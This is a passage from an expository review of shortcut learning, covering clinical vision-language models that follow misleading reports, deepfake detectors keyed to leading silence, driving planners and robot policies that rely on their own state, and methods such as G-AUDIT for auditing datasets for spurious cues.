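Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, gave six open models 10,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports and 2,000 retinal scans with clinical notes, and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal or the patient had glaucoma. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of another real patient who had the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image made little difference. Replacing the text pushed performance far below chance because the models followed the new text, and they were often confident in their wrong answers. Med-LLaVA, one of the two medical models, was less affected but showed the same tendency.

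The researchers had not trained these models on either task, so the preference for text must come from the models' earlier training, not from competition between reports and images in these collections.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues repeated the chest X-ray test with eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 1,000 X-rays, half normal and half with exactly one of five conditions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

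| Model | Matching image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |

Both swaps give the model an X-ray and a text that disagree, and they differ only in scoring. The "text swapped" column counts answers that match the X-ray, and the "image swapped" column counts answers that match the text. GPT-5's answers therefore matched the text in about 82% of conflicts, compared with 83% when it had no X-ray. Adding a contradictory X-ray changed the result by only about one percentage point, although GPT-5 classified 67% of the X-rays correctly without any text.

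This doesn't prove that GPT-5 was wrong to rely on the text. The labels in this collection, MIMIC-CXR, come from the radiology reports, so a report is close to an answer key. The model also could not have detected that the text belonged to someone else. If one source is right 83% of the time and the other 67%, always following the first can be the most accurate rule, as with the scanner in the two-hospital example.

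Telling the models to give the image priority over the report had no meaningful effect under either swap. But a similar instruction removed most of the errors in Avelar's experiment with false scan headers, perhaps because those models had already detected the defect in the image.

Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five earlier reports on other examinations, such as a knee X-ray, a brain scan and a wrist ultrasound. GPT-5 wrote these reports to be normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal when it was normal. With all five reports, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 lost only two points and Gemini 3 Pro lost one. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray report, which a doctor might consider, but the others were irrelevant to the question. The two strongest models could evidently ignore irrelevant text, but they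 still followed a report about the relevant part of the body when it contradicted the image.

Outside medicine, *Words or Vision* (2025) gave general vision-language models text that contradicted a picture and found that they also tended to follow the text. This tendency was stronger in open models than in proprietary ones, and weakest in Claude Sonnet.

### When the only text is the question

Even a question with no clinical history can suggest an answer, because it names the finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared eight systems to test how much models rely on the X-ray when the text contains little more than the question. Five systems were multimodal, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier based on RAD-DINO that received only the X-ray.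 Most of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions asked whether a particular finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report matched the image.

For the questions about findings, the researchers kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. One swap preserved the correct answer, and the other reversed it. They then counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed. A system that uses the X-ray properly should change its answer rarely in the first swap and often in the second.

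| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |
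| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

Balanced accuracy averages a system's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med always answered yes, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three multimodal systems used the image.

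Ordinary accuracy concealed these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an X-ray, was right on 55.3% of all the questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On a subset of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat every multimodal system that used the image. It had a strong tendency to answer yes, and answering yes every time would have scored 100%. (Whole benchmarks can have this weakness, since models can solve some exam questions from the wording alone.)

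Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 kept about half of their answers after the opposite swap, but that isn't enough to show that they were relying on the question. The RAD-DINO classifier received no text and still kept about 40% of its answers, so it must have misread many of the replacement X-rays, or the labels were wrong. The same problems could explain most of the answers that the multimodal systems kept. This test is therefore better at showing that a system ignores the image than at measuring how much the text influences a system that does use it.

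Covering the relevant part of the image has a similar limitation. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, the three multimodal systems that used images changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. In a similar test on 100 of these cases, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed 13.3%. Evidence often remained outside the covered area, so keeping the same answer doesn't prove that a reader took it from the text. The radiologists were still much better at the task overall, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 questions, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

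MedGemma-1.5-4B was tested in both this study and the 2026 swap experiment, which both used X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. When the text was only a question, an X-ray with the opposite label changed 53.5% of the model's correct answers. When the text was a report, an X-ray with the opposite label reduced the model's agreement with the report's label only from 79% to 74%. The questions and patients differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model uses the image much less when a report is available. This agrees with Buckley and colleagues' finding that the image contributed least when the text was most informative.

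### When the text should prevail

Doctors use the history too, and they should. *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* notes that pathologists and radiologists use clinical context when they write reports, and predicts that a patient's age, symptoms and tumour location will help models interpret microscope images of brain tumours. A shadow on a lung means something different in a patient with a fever and a cough than in someone who has lost weight over several months. Penalising a model for every answer that changes with the history would therefore include cases where the answer should change.

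A model that uses both inputs soundly will follow the clinical history when the image is ambiguous, but let a clear image override it. Suppose the history puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If the X-ray has an appearance that is 20 times as common in patients without pneumonia as in those with it, the odds fall to 1 to 5, and the model should no longer favour pneumonia. If the appearance is only twice as common without pneumonia, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour, so the model should still favour it. A model that reports about an 80% chance of pneumonia for both X-rays is using the text as a shortcut.

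Relying on the text is thus sound only if the image can override it when the two conflict, and is otherwise a shortcut. The best test uses images that the model can interpret correctly without the text, since otherwise it may follow the text simply because it can't read the image. Buckley and colleagues' test of misleading text comes closest to this, and the models mostly failed it. Restrepo and colleagues' swaps mix clear images with ambiguous ones, so some answers that followed the text were probably reasonable. However, GPT-5 followed the text almost as often with a contradictory X-ray as with none, and it is unlikely that nearly all the X-rays were too ambiguous to matter.

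Doctors can also trust the text over the image. Buckley and colleagues mention a patient with tethered cord syndrome, a spinal cord condition, whose doctors repeatedly overlooked the signs on an MRI scan because they relied on the written interpretation. The preprint doesn't include a test of human readers on the misleading histories, so we can't tell whether doctors would have resisted them better than the models did. But a model with the same habit is a poor safeguard against such errors, because it will tend to repeat the written interpretation that misled the doctor.

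A patient history written before the scan is separate evidence, and combining it with the image can improve the diagnosis. But a radiologist's report on the same scan already interprets the image, so a high score with the report attached is weak evidence that the model can interpret a scan nobody has reported on yet.

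## Silence, vehicle speed and robot state as shortcuts outside medicine

Many of the shortcuts described so far came from decisions hospital staff made, such as when to order a test or which scanner to use. Recordings of speech, driving and robot arms contain similar cues, because people also decide how to edit a clip, when to brake and where to put a camera.

### Deepfakes that begin with silence

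A deepfake detector classifies a video as real or fake, ideally from signs such as lips that don't match the words. Two of the most widely used datasets are FakeAVCeleb, with about 21,000 videos, and AV-Deepfake1M, with more than a million. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that the fakes in both datasets begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than one frame of ordinary video. This silence alone is enough to separate real from fake videos almost perfectly.

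In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake that has a synthetic voice. One speech synthesiser produced all these voices, so the silence probably comes from the synthesiser or from the step that attached its output to the video. The fakes in AV-Deepfake1M are real clips with individual words changed, so their silence more likely comes from reassembling or saving the file.

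Klemt and colleagues then measured reliance. They trained a detector that uses both sound and picture, and tested it on the original videos and on copies without the opening silence. Each test used a type of fake that they had left out of training. The effect was largest for real video with a fake voice:

| Where each training clip began | AUC on original videos | AUC without the silence |
|---|---|---|
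| At the start of the video | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| At a random point | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A detector that seemed perfect on clips where only the voice was fake came close to guessing once a few hundredths of a second of silence were cut from the start. Its score fell by less than 10 percentage points on the other types of fake, which also alter the picture. Starting the training clips at random points nearly removed the reliance on silence, because most clips no longer included the opening. However, a simpler version of the detector, trained only to tell real from fake and not to name the type of fake, scored just 0.67 on fake voices after the same change, because it had learned little about them beyond the shortcut.

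A newer collection, DeepSpeak v1, is better balanced because most of its real and fake videos begin with some silence. But the shortest silences occur mostly in the lip-sync fakes, and trimming them lowered the AUC on those fakes by 4 to 9 points for detectors trained on the start of each video.

Researchers had already seen this problem in audio without video. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) used only the length of the opening silence to tell real from synthetic speech in the ASVspoof 2019 challenge data, with up to 85% accuracy. When they trained an established detector, RawNet2, on trimmed audio, its equal error rate (the error rate at the cut-off where misses and false alarms are equally common) rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Smeu and colleagues note that in ASVspoof the real speech had the silence. A detector that learned this cue there would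 be misled by it on FakeAVCeleb.

Removing the silence has not solved deepfake detection. *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection* (Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more recent detectors attend mainly to meaningful parts of the video but still generalise poorly to realistic data. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to AV-Deepfake1M, whose many distortions include simulated padding at the start or end of clips. The padding could make the silence less informative if real and fake clips receive it equally often.

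### Diagnoses from the silent parts of a recording

Alzheimer's disease affects speech, so researchers have trained models to detect it from recordings of people describing a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of such recordings. They used transcript timestamps to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the parts where nobody spoke, then fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec 2.0 on each. They did the same with Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital.

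| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |

The model did best on the Pitt corpus when it was given only the silent parts of each recording, and it was probably using the background noise in them. Noise reduction doesn't change the length of the silence, but it removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Silence could in principle be real evidence, because long pauses can be a symptom of dementia. However, the researchers had joined the silent parts into one piece, which hid the length of individual pauses.

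In another test, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech and then gave it only the interviewer's. It identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings. An interviewer may speak differently to a confused patient, which could explain a modest result like the Mandarin one. The much higher Pitt figure suggests that the model recognised the recording conditions, which both speakers shared. The study doesn't establish why these conditions differed between patients and healthy volunteers.

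In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) repeated the silence test on five other clinical speech collections and reported that silence often did as well as the full recordings or better. The evidence is uneven. For dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control in speech, silence scored slightly higher than full recordings with wav2vec 2.0 (a weighted F1 of 0.90 against 0.87). But that collection has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them contains about three people. For depression, silence and full recordings tied at 0.74. About 76% of the participants were not depressed, so a model that labelled everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66, and neither input improved much on that. On the two Parkinson's collections, silence did worse than full recordings (0.65 against 0.75, and 0.46 against 0.74).

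The fifth collection contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted each recording's location instead of a diagnosis. They scored 0.89 from silence and 0.85 from full recordings. Location can therefore be predicted from the background, so it could become a shortcut in any collection where patients and volunteers were recorded in different places.

### Planners that follow the car's own speed

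A self-driving car's planner predicts the path the car should take over the next few seconds. It usually receives camera images and *ego status*, data about the car's motion such as its speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction it is facing). In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, to test how much planners need the cameras. They built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the ego status and a command such as "turn left", and compared it with two much more complex planners, UniAD and VAD.

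| Planner | Ego status | Average distance from the human driver's path | Predicted collisions | Paths that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Ego-MLP, without cameras | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

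Ego-MLP, which uses no camera input, matched the best planners on the two usual measures, distance from the human path and collisions. VAD without ego status did worse on distance than a rule that always drives straight on. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the car's current motion is usually enough to predict its path. Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure because the usual ones barely penalise a path that leaves the road. Ego-MLP does worse than UniAD and VAD on this measure.

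They also tested VAD's reliance on each input. Replacing every camera image with a blank one increased its average distance error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect any objects. Halving the reported speed increased the error to 3.19 metres. Some sensitivity to speed is correct, since a slower car covers less ground, so the blank-image result is better evidence of a shortcut. But blanking the images also increased predicted collisions from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the planner was making some use of the cameras.

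Ego status also seems to have reduced what the planner learned from the cameras, much as clinical text can reduce what a model learns from images. When Li and colleagues added ego status to their own camera-based planner, it converged much faster, but its image features concentrated on the area immediately around the car, often behind it, instead of the road ahead.

### Why recorded drives reward the shortcut

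This scoring method is called *open-loop* testing. At each moment, the planner receives the recorded situation and predicts the next few seconds. Its score depends on how closely the prediction matches what the human did. The prediction never moves the car, so the next situation again comes from the human's driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when the driver sees a pedestrian and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Just before the driver brakes, a planner that continues the car's current motion will overestimate the distance travelled over the next three seconds by ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 metres. Once the acceleration reading shows the braking, the same planner predicts the path almost perfectly. It is penalised only for predictions made in the three seconds before braking began, although it never detected the pedestrian.

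In *closed-loop* testing, the planner controls a car, usually in a simulator, and its decisions determine what input it receives next. No human brakes for a pedestrian, so the acceleration reading stays at zero and a planner that relies on it keeps driving. In a recording, by contrast, the ego status partly reflects what the driver saw. Li and colleagues tested only on recorded drives, so their results don't show how often these planners would crash. Closed-loop testing in a simulator is also limited, because simulated images and road users differ from real ones.

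The problem is well known in *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. In the standard example, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) compares a model that brakes only when this light is on with a better one that brakes when a pedestrian is in view. The first model copies the recordings well but can't start braking, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the confounder, because it causes both the braking and the light.

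de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called this "causal misidentification" and showed that giving a model more information can make it perform worse. They found it in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. To work out which inputs really cause the expert's actions, their method lets the model act in the environment or ask the expert, since the recordings alone don't settle the question.

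*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two related failures. In the *inertia problem*, a driving model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the *copycat problem*, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. Both rules are nearly always right in recordings, because people only occasionally change what they are doing.

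### Robots that follow their own position

A robot *policy* is a model that chooses the robot's next movement. Many policies receive camera images and the robot's state, meaning its joint angles or hand position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0, a widely used policy, to put a pen in a holder. The table was 80 cm high in every demonstration, and they then tested the policy at other heights, with 30 attempts at each.

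| Input to the policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and robot state | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and a state corrected for the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

All four versions were perfect at the original height, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. In the second row, the researchers changed only the reported state, shifting it by the change in the table's height, and the policy succeeded every time, so the new images were not the problem. The policy had apparently learned which movement to make at each absolute height of the hand, instead of using the images to locate the pen.

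Removing the state also helped with other tasks and movements. When a shirt-folding robot's arms were shifted sideways by 15 cm, its success rate was 18% with the state and 83% without it. Two other kinds of policy showed the same pattern on the pen task. Collecting more varied demonstrations was much less effective. After training with table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy with state input succeeded in 12% of attempts at 72 and 90 cm.

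Some policies need the robot's state. Zhao and colleagues' policies chose how far to move the hand from its current position, so the same view of the pen required the same movement at any height. When the policies instead chose changes in joint angles, removing the state didn't help, and they failed every attempt with a moved table or pen holder. The same change in joint angles moves the hand differently depending on the arm's current pose, so such a policy needs that pose as an input.

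A camera can also provide a shortcut of this kind. With the table at 100 cm, the policy without state input failed every time with an overhead camera and succeeded every time with only the wrist cameras. The overhead view changes when the table moves, but the wrist cameras move with the hand, so their view can stay the same as in training.

### Robots that follow the camera's position

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot demonstrations from many separately collected datasets. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another dataset. The policies ignored the instruction, probably because the scene resembled those in the dataset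 with the can.

The researchers reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position, then gave it the instruction for one task with the camera in the other task's position. π0 succeeded 20% of the time and often performed the task associated with the camera position. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%, and π0 stopped performing the wrong task. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other camera position raised success from 20% to 55%.

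Xing and colleagues explain this using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *u* be the task and *v* the camera position. Suppose that two equally large datasets share no tasks or camera positions, and that the two variables are independent within each dataset. Then the normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1, is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

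where *C* adds up the entropies (in bits) of the tasks and camera positions within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one position, *C* is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera position fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four positions in each dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

However, the camera position still reveals which dataset a demonstration comes from, which rules out half of the tasks. Variety within each dataset only makes the position less useful for guessing the exact task. To remove the cue, the datasets have to overlap, as they did once the third object appeared from both positions. Variety can even make the problem worse: when Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

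Visual cues dominated the text here, the reverse of the usual pattern in the clinical studies. Xing and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot datasets look very different from each other but have similar instructions, so the visual differences are easier to learn. The preference for text in medical models may therefore depend on their data and training rather than being a general property of models that combine text with images.

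### What makes each cue available

The silence in fake videos is an artifact of the editing software, so different software could leave no silence or put it in the real clips. Camera position is linked to task because each laboratory films its own tasks with its own setup. The background noise in the Pitt corpus may have a similar origin. More data collected in the same way would preserve such a link, but a small amount of data designed to break it can help a great deal, as the third object did.

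A car's speed is a more persistent cue because it results from the driver's past actions. Competent drivers slow down for hazards everywhere, so their speed will also predict their next action in recordings from another city. An external test on those recordings could therefore miss the shortcut, which fails when the model itself has to drive. A robot's state also results from its past movements, but it revealed the pen's height only because the researchers had kept the table at 80 cm.

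## Auditing a dataset for cues that predict the answer

Before training a model, researchers could have found many of the shortcuts described so far by counting examples. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and nearly three-quarters of nuScenes is straight driving. In a *dataset audit*, the auditor does this counting systematically, listing everything recorded about each example and measuring how well each attribute predicts the answer and how easily a model could detect it in the main input. The auditor then ranks the attributes that score high on both measures.

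Besides age, sex and race, the list of variables to check should include scanner model, clinic, date, file size and whether a value is missing, since any of these can reveal where an example came from.

### How strongly an attribute predicts the answer

Phi and Cramér's V both measure this. The formula for V is

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))).

Here *n* is the number of examples and *k* is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. To compute χ², one squares the difference between the actual count for each combination of categories and the count expected if the variables were unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. In the earlier two-site example, the expected count for each of the four combinations of site and disease is 250 patients, and each actual count differs from it by 200. So χ² = 4 × 200²/250 = 640, and V = √(640/1000) = 0.8, the same as phi.

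Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the answer *Y* disappears once the attribute *A* is known:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

The entropy *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Half of the 1,000 patients are sick, so H(Y) is 1 bit. At either site the split is 90 to 10, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The site therefore provides 0.53 bits about the disease, while the true sign of disease provides only 0.28.

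These measures usually assess one attribute at a time, so they can miss combinations. Suppose two hospitals each have scanners X and Y. The first uses X for its sick patients and Y for its healthy ones, and the second does the reverse. If these four groups of patients are the same size, neither the hospital nor the scanner alone predicts disease, but together they determine it.

A metadata-only model can detect such combinations. It receives all the recorded attributes but no image, and its score is a baseline for any model that also receives the image. In the two-site example, the baseline is an AUC of 0.90. In Badgeley and colleagues' study of hip fractures at Mount Sinai, hospital-process data gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. A baseline that high is a reason to distrust a good score from an image model, although it doesn't show what the image model relies on.

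### Whether the input reveals the attribute

An attribute that predicts the answer can mislead an image model only if the image reveals it. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) call how strongly an attribute is linked to the answer its *utility*, and how easily it can be predicted from the image its *detectability*. To measure detectability, they divide the images into three parts, train a network on two of them to predict the attribute, and test it on the third, repeating this until every image has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. Using a network matters because simpler measures can understate how much the image reveals about an attribute, as the nHSIC did for Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic devices.

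A network can sometimes predict the site from signs of disease alone, even if the scanners left no trace in the images. In the two-site example, the sign of disease is present in 370 of the 500 patients at site A and 130 of the 500 at site B, so a network using only this sign could predict the site correctly 74% of the time. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an "invisible artifact", a made-up label that they correlated with whether the lesion was malignant, while leaving the skin images unchanged. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the made-up label well above chance.

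The solution is to measure detectability separately among patients with the same diagnosis, using conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y),

where *Â* is the network's prediction of the attribute. Among the sick patients in the two-site example, the sign is present in 80% at both sites, so it says nothing about the site. The same is true among the healthy patients at 20%. The sign's contribution falls to zero, while a real scanner trace would still identify the site within each group. For the invisible artifact, the confidence intervals for this measure always included zero.

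The correction reduced sensitivity only a little. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images and made it progressively fainter, past the point where people could see it. At a standard deviation of 0.05, detection was still essentially perfect. At 0.01, the network's AUC was only 0.71, but a statistical test based on the conditional measure still detected the noise. At 0.001, the network performed close to chance and the test did not detect the noise.

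They also planted various artifacts in the images, at different correlations with malignancy. The test detected the artifact in 32 of 36 cases. The other four used very light JPEG compression, which had a negligible effect on models trained to detect malignancy. Artifacts with higher utility generally caused a larger loss of AUC when the correlation reversed, and among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause a larger loss. This supports ranking attributes by both utility and detectability.

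Pavlak and colleagues then audited the real attributes of HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They excluded age, sex and the lesion's location as clinically relevant, and ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and surgical ink. The source scored higher on both measures than rulers and ink, even though those are easier to notice in a photograph.

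### G-AUDIT

The same group, led by Mathias Unberath at Johns Hopkins University, worked with the US Food and Drug Administration to extend the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

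The method had to change to handle data other than images. Conditioning on the answer is right when the disease determines what the image looks like, but it can be wrong when the input determines the answer, as when an annotator reads a sentence and decides whether it is stigmatising. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two conditions that each raise the risk of death. Among patients who died, those without one condition are more likely to have had the other, even if the two are unrelated in general. Conditioning on death would therefore create a spurious link between them, so G-AUDIT omits the conditioning in such cases.

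The first audit covered ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images of skin, and treated malignancy as the answer. Both measures are normalised, so a utility of 1 would mean that the attribute determines the answer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
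| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width rank highest. The networks could detect the original image size even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic, so the top three rows may describe one underlying cue. Skin colour shows why the audit needs both measures. It is fairly detectable, but it doesn't predict malignancy in this collection, so a model would gain nothing from using it by itself.

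A utility as small as 0.05 can still matter, and raw values can't be compared between datasets, so G-AUDIT has an optional calibration step. The researchers insert an obvious artificial mark, such as a watermark, and vary how well it predicts the answer. They train a model at each level, then test it on images where the mark always points to the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

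To interpret this figure, suppose the link between site and disease in the two-site example were much weaker, with 63% of the sick patients and 37% of the healthy ones at site A. The site would then provide about 0.05 bits about the disease, and phi would be 0.26. The best predictor that used both scanner and sign would have an AUC of 0.84. If every sick patient came from site B and every healthy one from site A, its AUC would fall to 0.64, also a drop of 0.2. But if the link disappeared, the AUC would fall only to 0.80. Most of the drop therefore comes from how extreme the test is, and a real change of hospital would probably lower the AUC less.

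Weak links still deserve attention. Bender and colleagues found bias in trained classifiers at a phi of 0.25, close to the value in this example. Image size in ISIC 2019 also appears to be very easy to extract, which can make a network favor it.

The second dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from medical records at Johns Hopkins, divided among three tasks about stigmatising language. Each excerpt centred on a word that might signal bias, with ten words on either side. In two tasks, on patients' compliance and on their appearance and demeanour, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model could therefore learn that certain specialties use more stigmatising language and judge an excerpt by the specialty it seems to come from. Relying on specialty could still affect groups unequally, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95%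 of the paediatric patients were Black. Drenkow and colleagues weren't sure whether the text determined the label or the reverse, so they measured detectability both ways and found only small differences.

The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for example, appeared as a negative placeholder, which any model could recognise. Ventilator use and treatment with drugs such as norepinephrine were also highly detectable. Assuming full detectability, some attributes had enough utility to lower AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

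An attribute can score high on both measures without being a shortcut. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients with dangerously low blood pressure, so its use partly reflects how ill the patient is and partly what the doctor decided. In the skin data, older patients may have more malignant lesions for biological reasons. The formulas can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate predictors, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to people who know the field.

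The study also doesn't show that models use the attributes it flags. The researchers trained models on skin-lesion and mortality tasks, then replaced each model's last layer to test which attributes the model encoded. In the intensive-care data, attributes that were easier to predict from the records were also easier to recover from the trained model, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. These results show only that the flagged attributes can be decoded from the model, so they still need the tests of reliance described in the next section.

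### How often different tests agree

G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores, whereas SHORTKIT-ML, an open-source package from Cajas and colleagues, runs many tests and counts how many flag the attribute. It works on *embeddings*, or an encoder's features, so it examines a particular encoder as well as the data. Like G-AUDIT, it needs recorded attributes. By its definition, a shortcut risk exists if the embeddings still depend on the attribute after accounting for the answer.

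The package has more than 20 methods, and Cajas and colleagues benchmarked 13. Some examine the embeddings, for example by training a simple classifier to predict the attribute, clustering the embeddings, or comparing each embedding dimension between groups. Others compare predictions between groups. Three look for examples that behave unusually while a model is training.

The researchers first made artificial embeddings for two groups and shifted a few numbers in one group relative to the other. When the shift was 0.2 standard deviations, five of the 12 applicable tests flagged it. At 0.8 and above, eight did, and the other four never flagged anything. However, three of the five tests that flagged the 0.2 shift also flagged every set of embeddings with no shift. Requiring at least seven flags eliminated these false alarms, but the 0.2 shift then went undetected.

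Cajas and colleagues recommend excluding those three tests for real data, which leaves ten. On embeddings from CheXpert X-rays, three to five of the ten flagged the patient's sex, and three or four flagged age and race. The counts for MIMIC-CXR were mostly two or three. On CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, seven of the ten detected each of three known links between gender and another attribute, such as heavy makeup.

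Even without the tests that always came back positive, no more than half of the rest agreed on any attribute of the chest X-rays. One of the remaining tests, based on frequencies in the embedding, also gave a false alarm every time on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers. The X-ray encoder RAD-DINO produces embeddings of 768 numbers, so this test's flags on the X-rays add little evidence.

Cajas and colleagues suggest that disagreement between tests reflects how an encoder stores an attribute. The simple classifier flagged sex for most encoders but never flagged race, while clustering flagged both. If they are right, race is stored in a more scattered form, and an audit that used only the simple classifier would miss it. But nobody knows the right answer for real embeddings, so the clustering test could instead be too sensitive. Two tests that had caught even the weakest artificial shift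 flagged nothing on the X-rays. Age and race also produced identical patterns of flags within every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to their fixed thresholds. The number of agreeing tests is therefore a rough guide, and a single interpretable result can be more informative, such as the simple classifier's F1 of 0.99 when predicting sex from RAD-DINO's MIMIC-CXR embeddings.

### Looking for cues nobody recorded

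None of these audits would have found the chest drains in ChestX-ray14, because the dataset had no column for them. A radiologist found them by looking at a model's errors. *Slice discovery* methods automate that search by finding groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. Domino, for example, does this by clustering embeddings.

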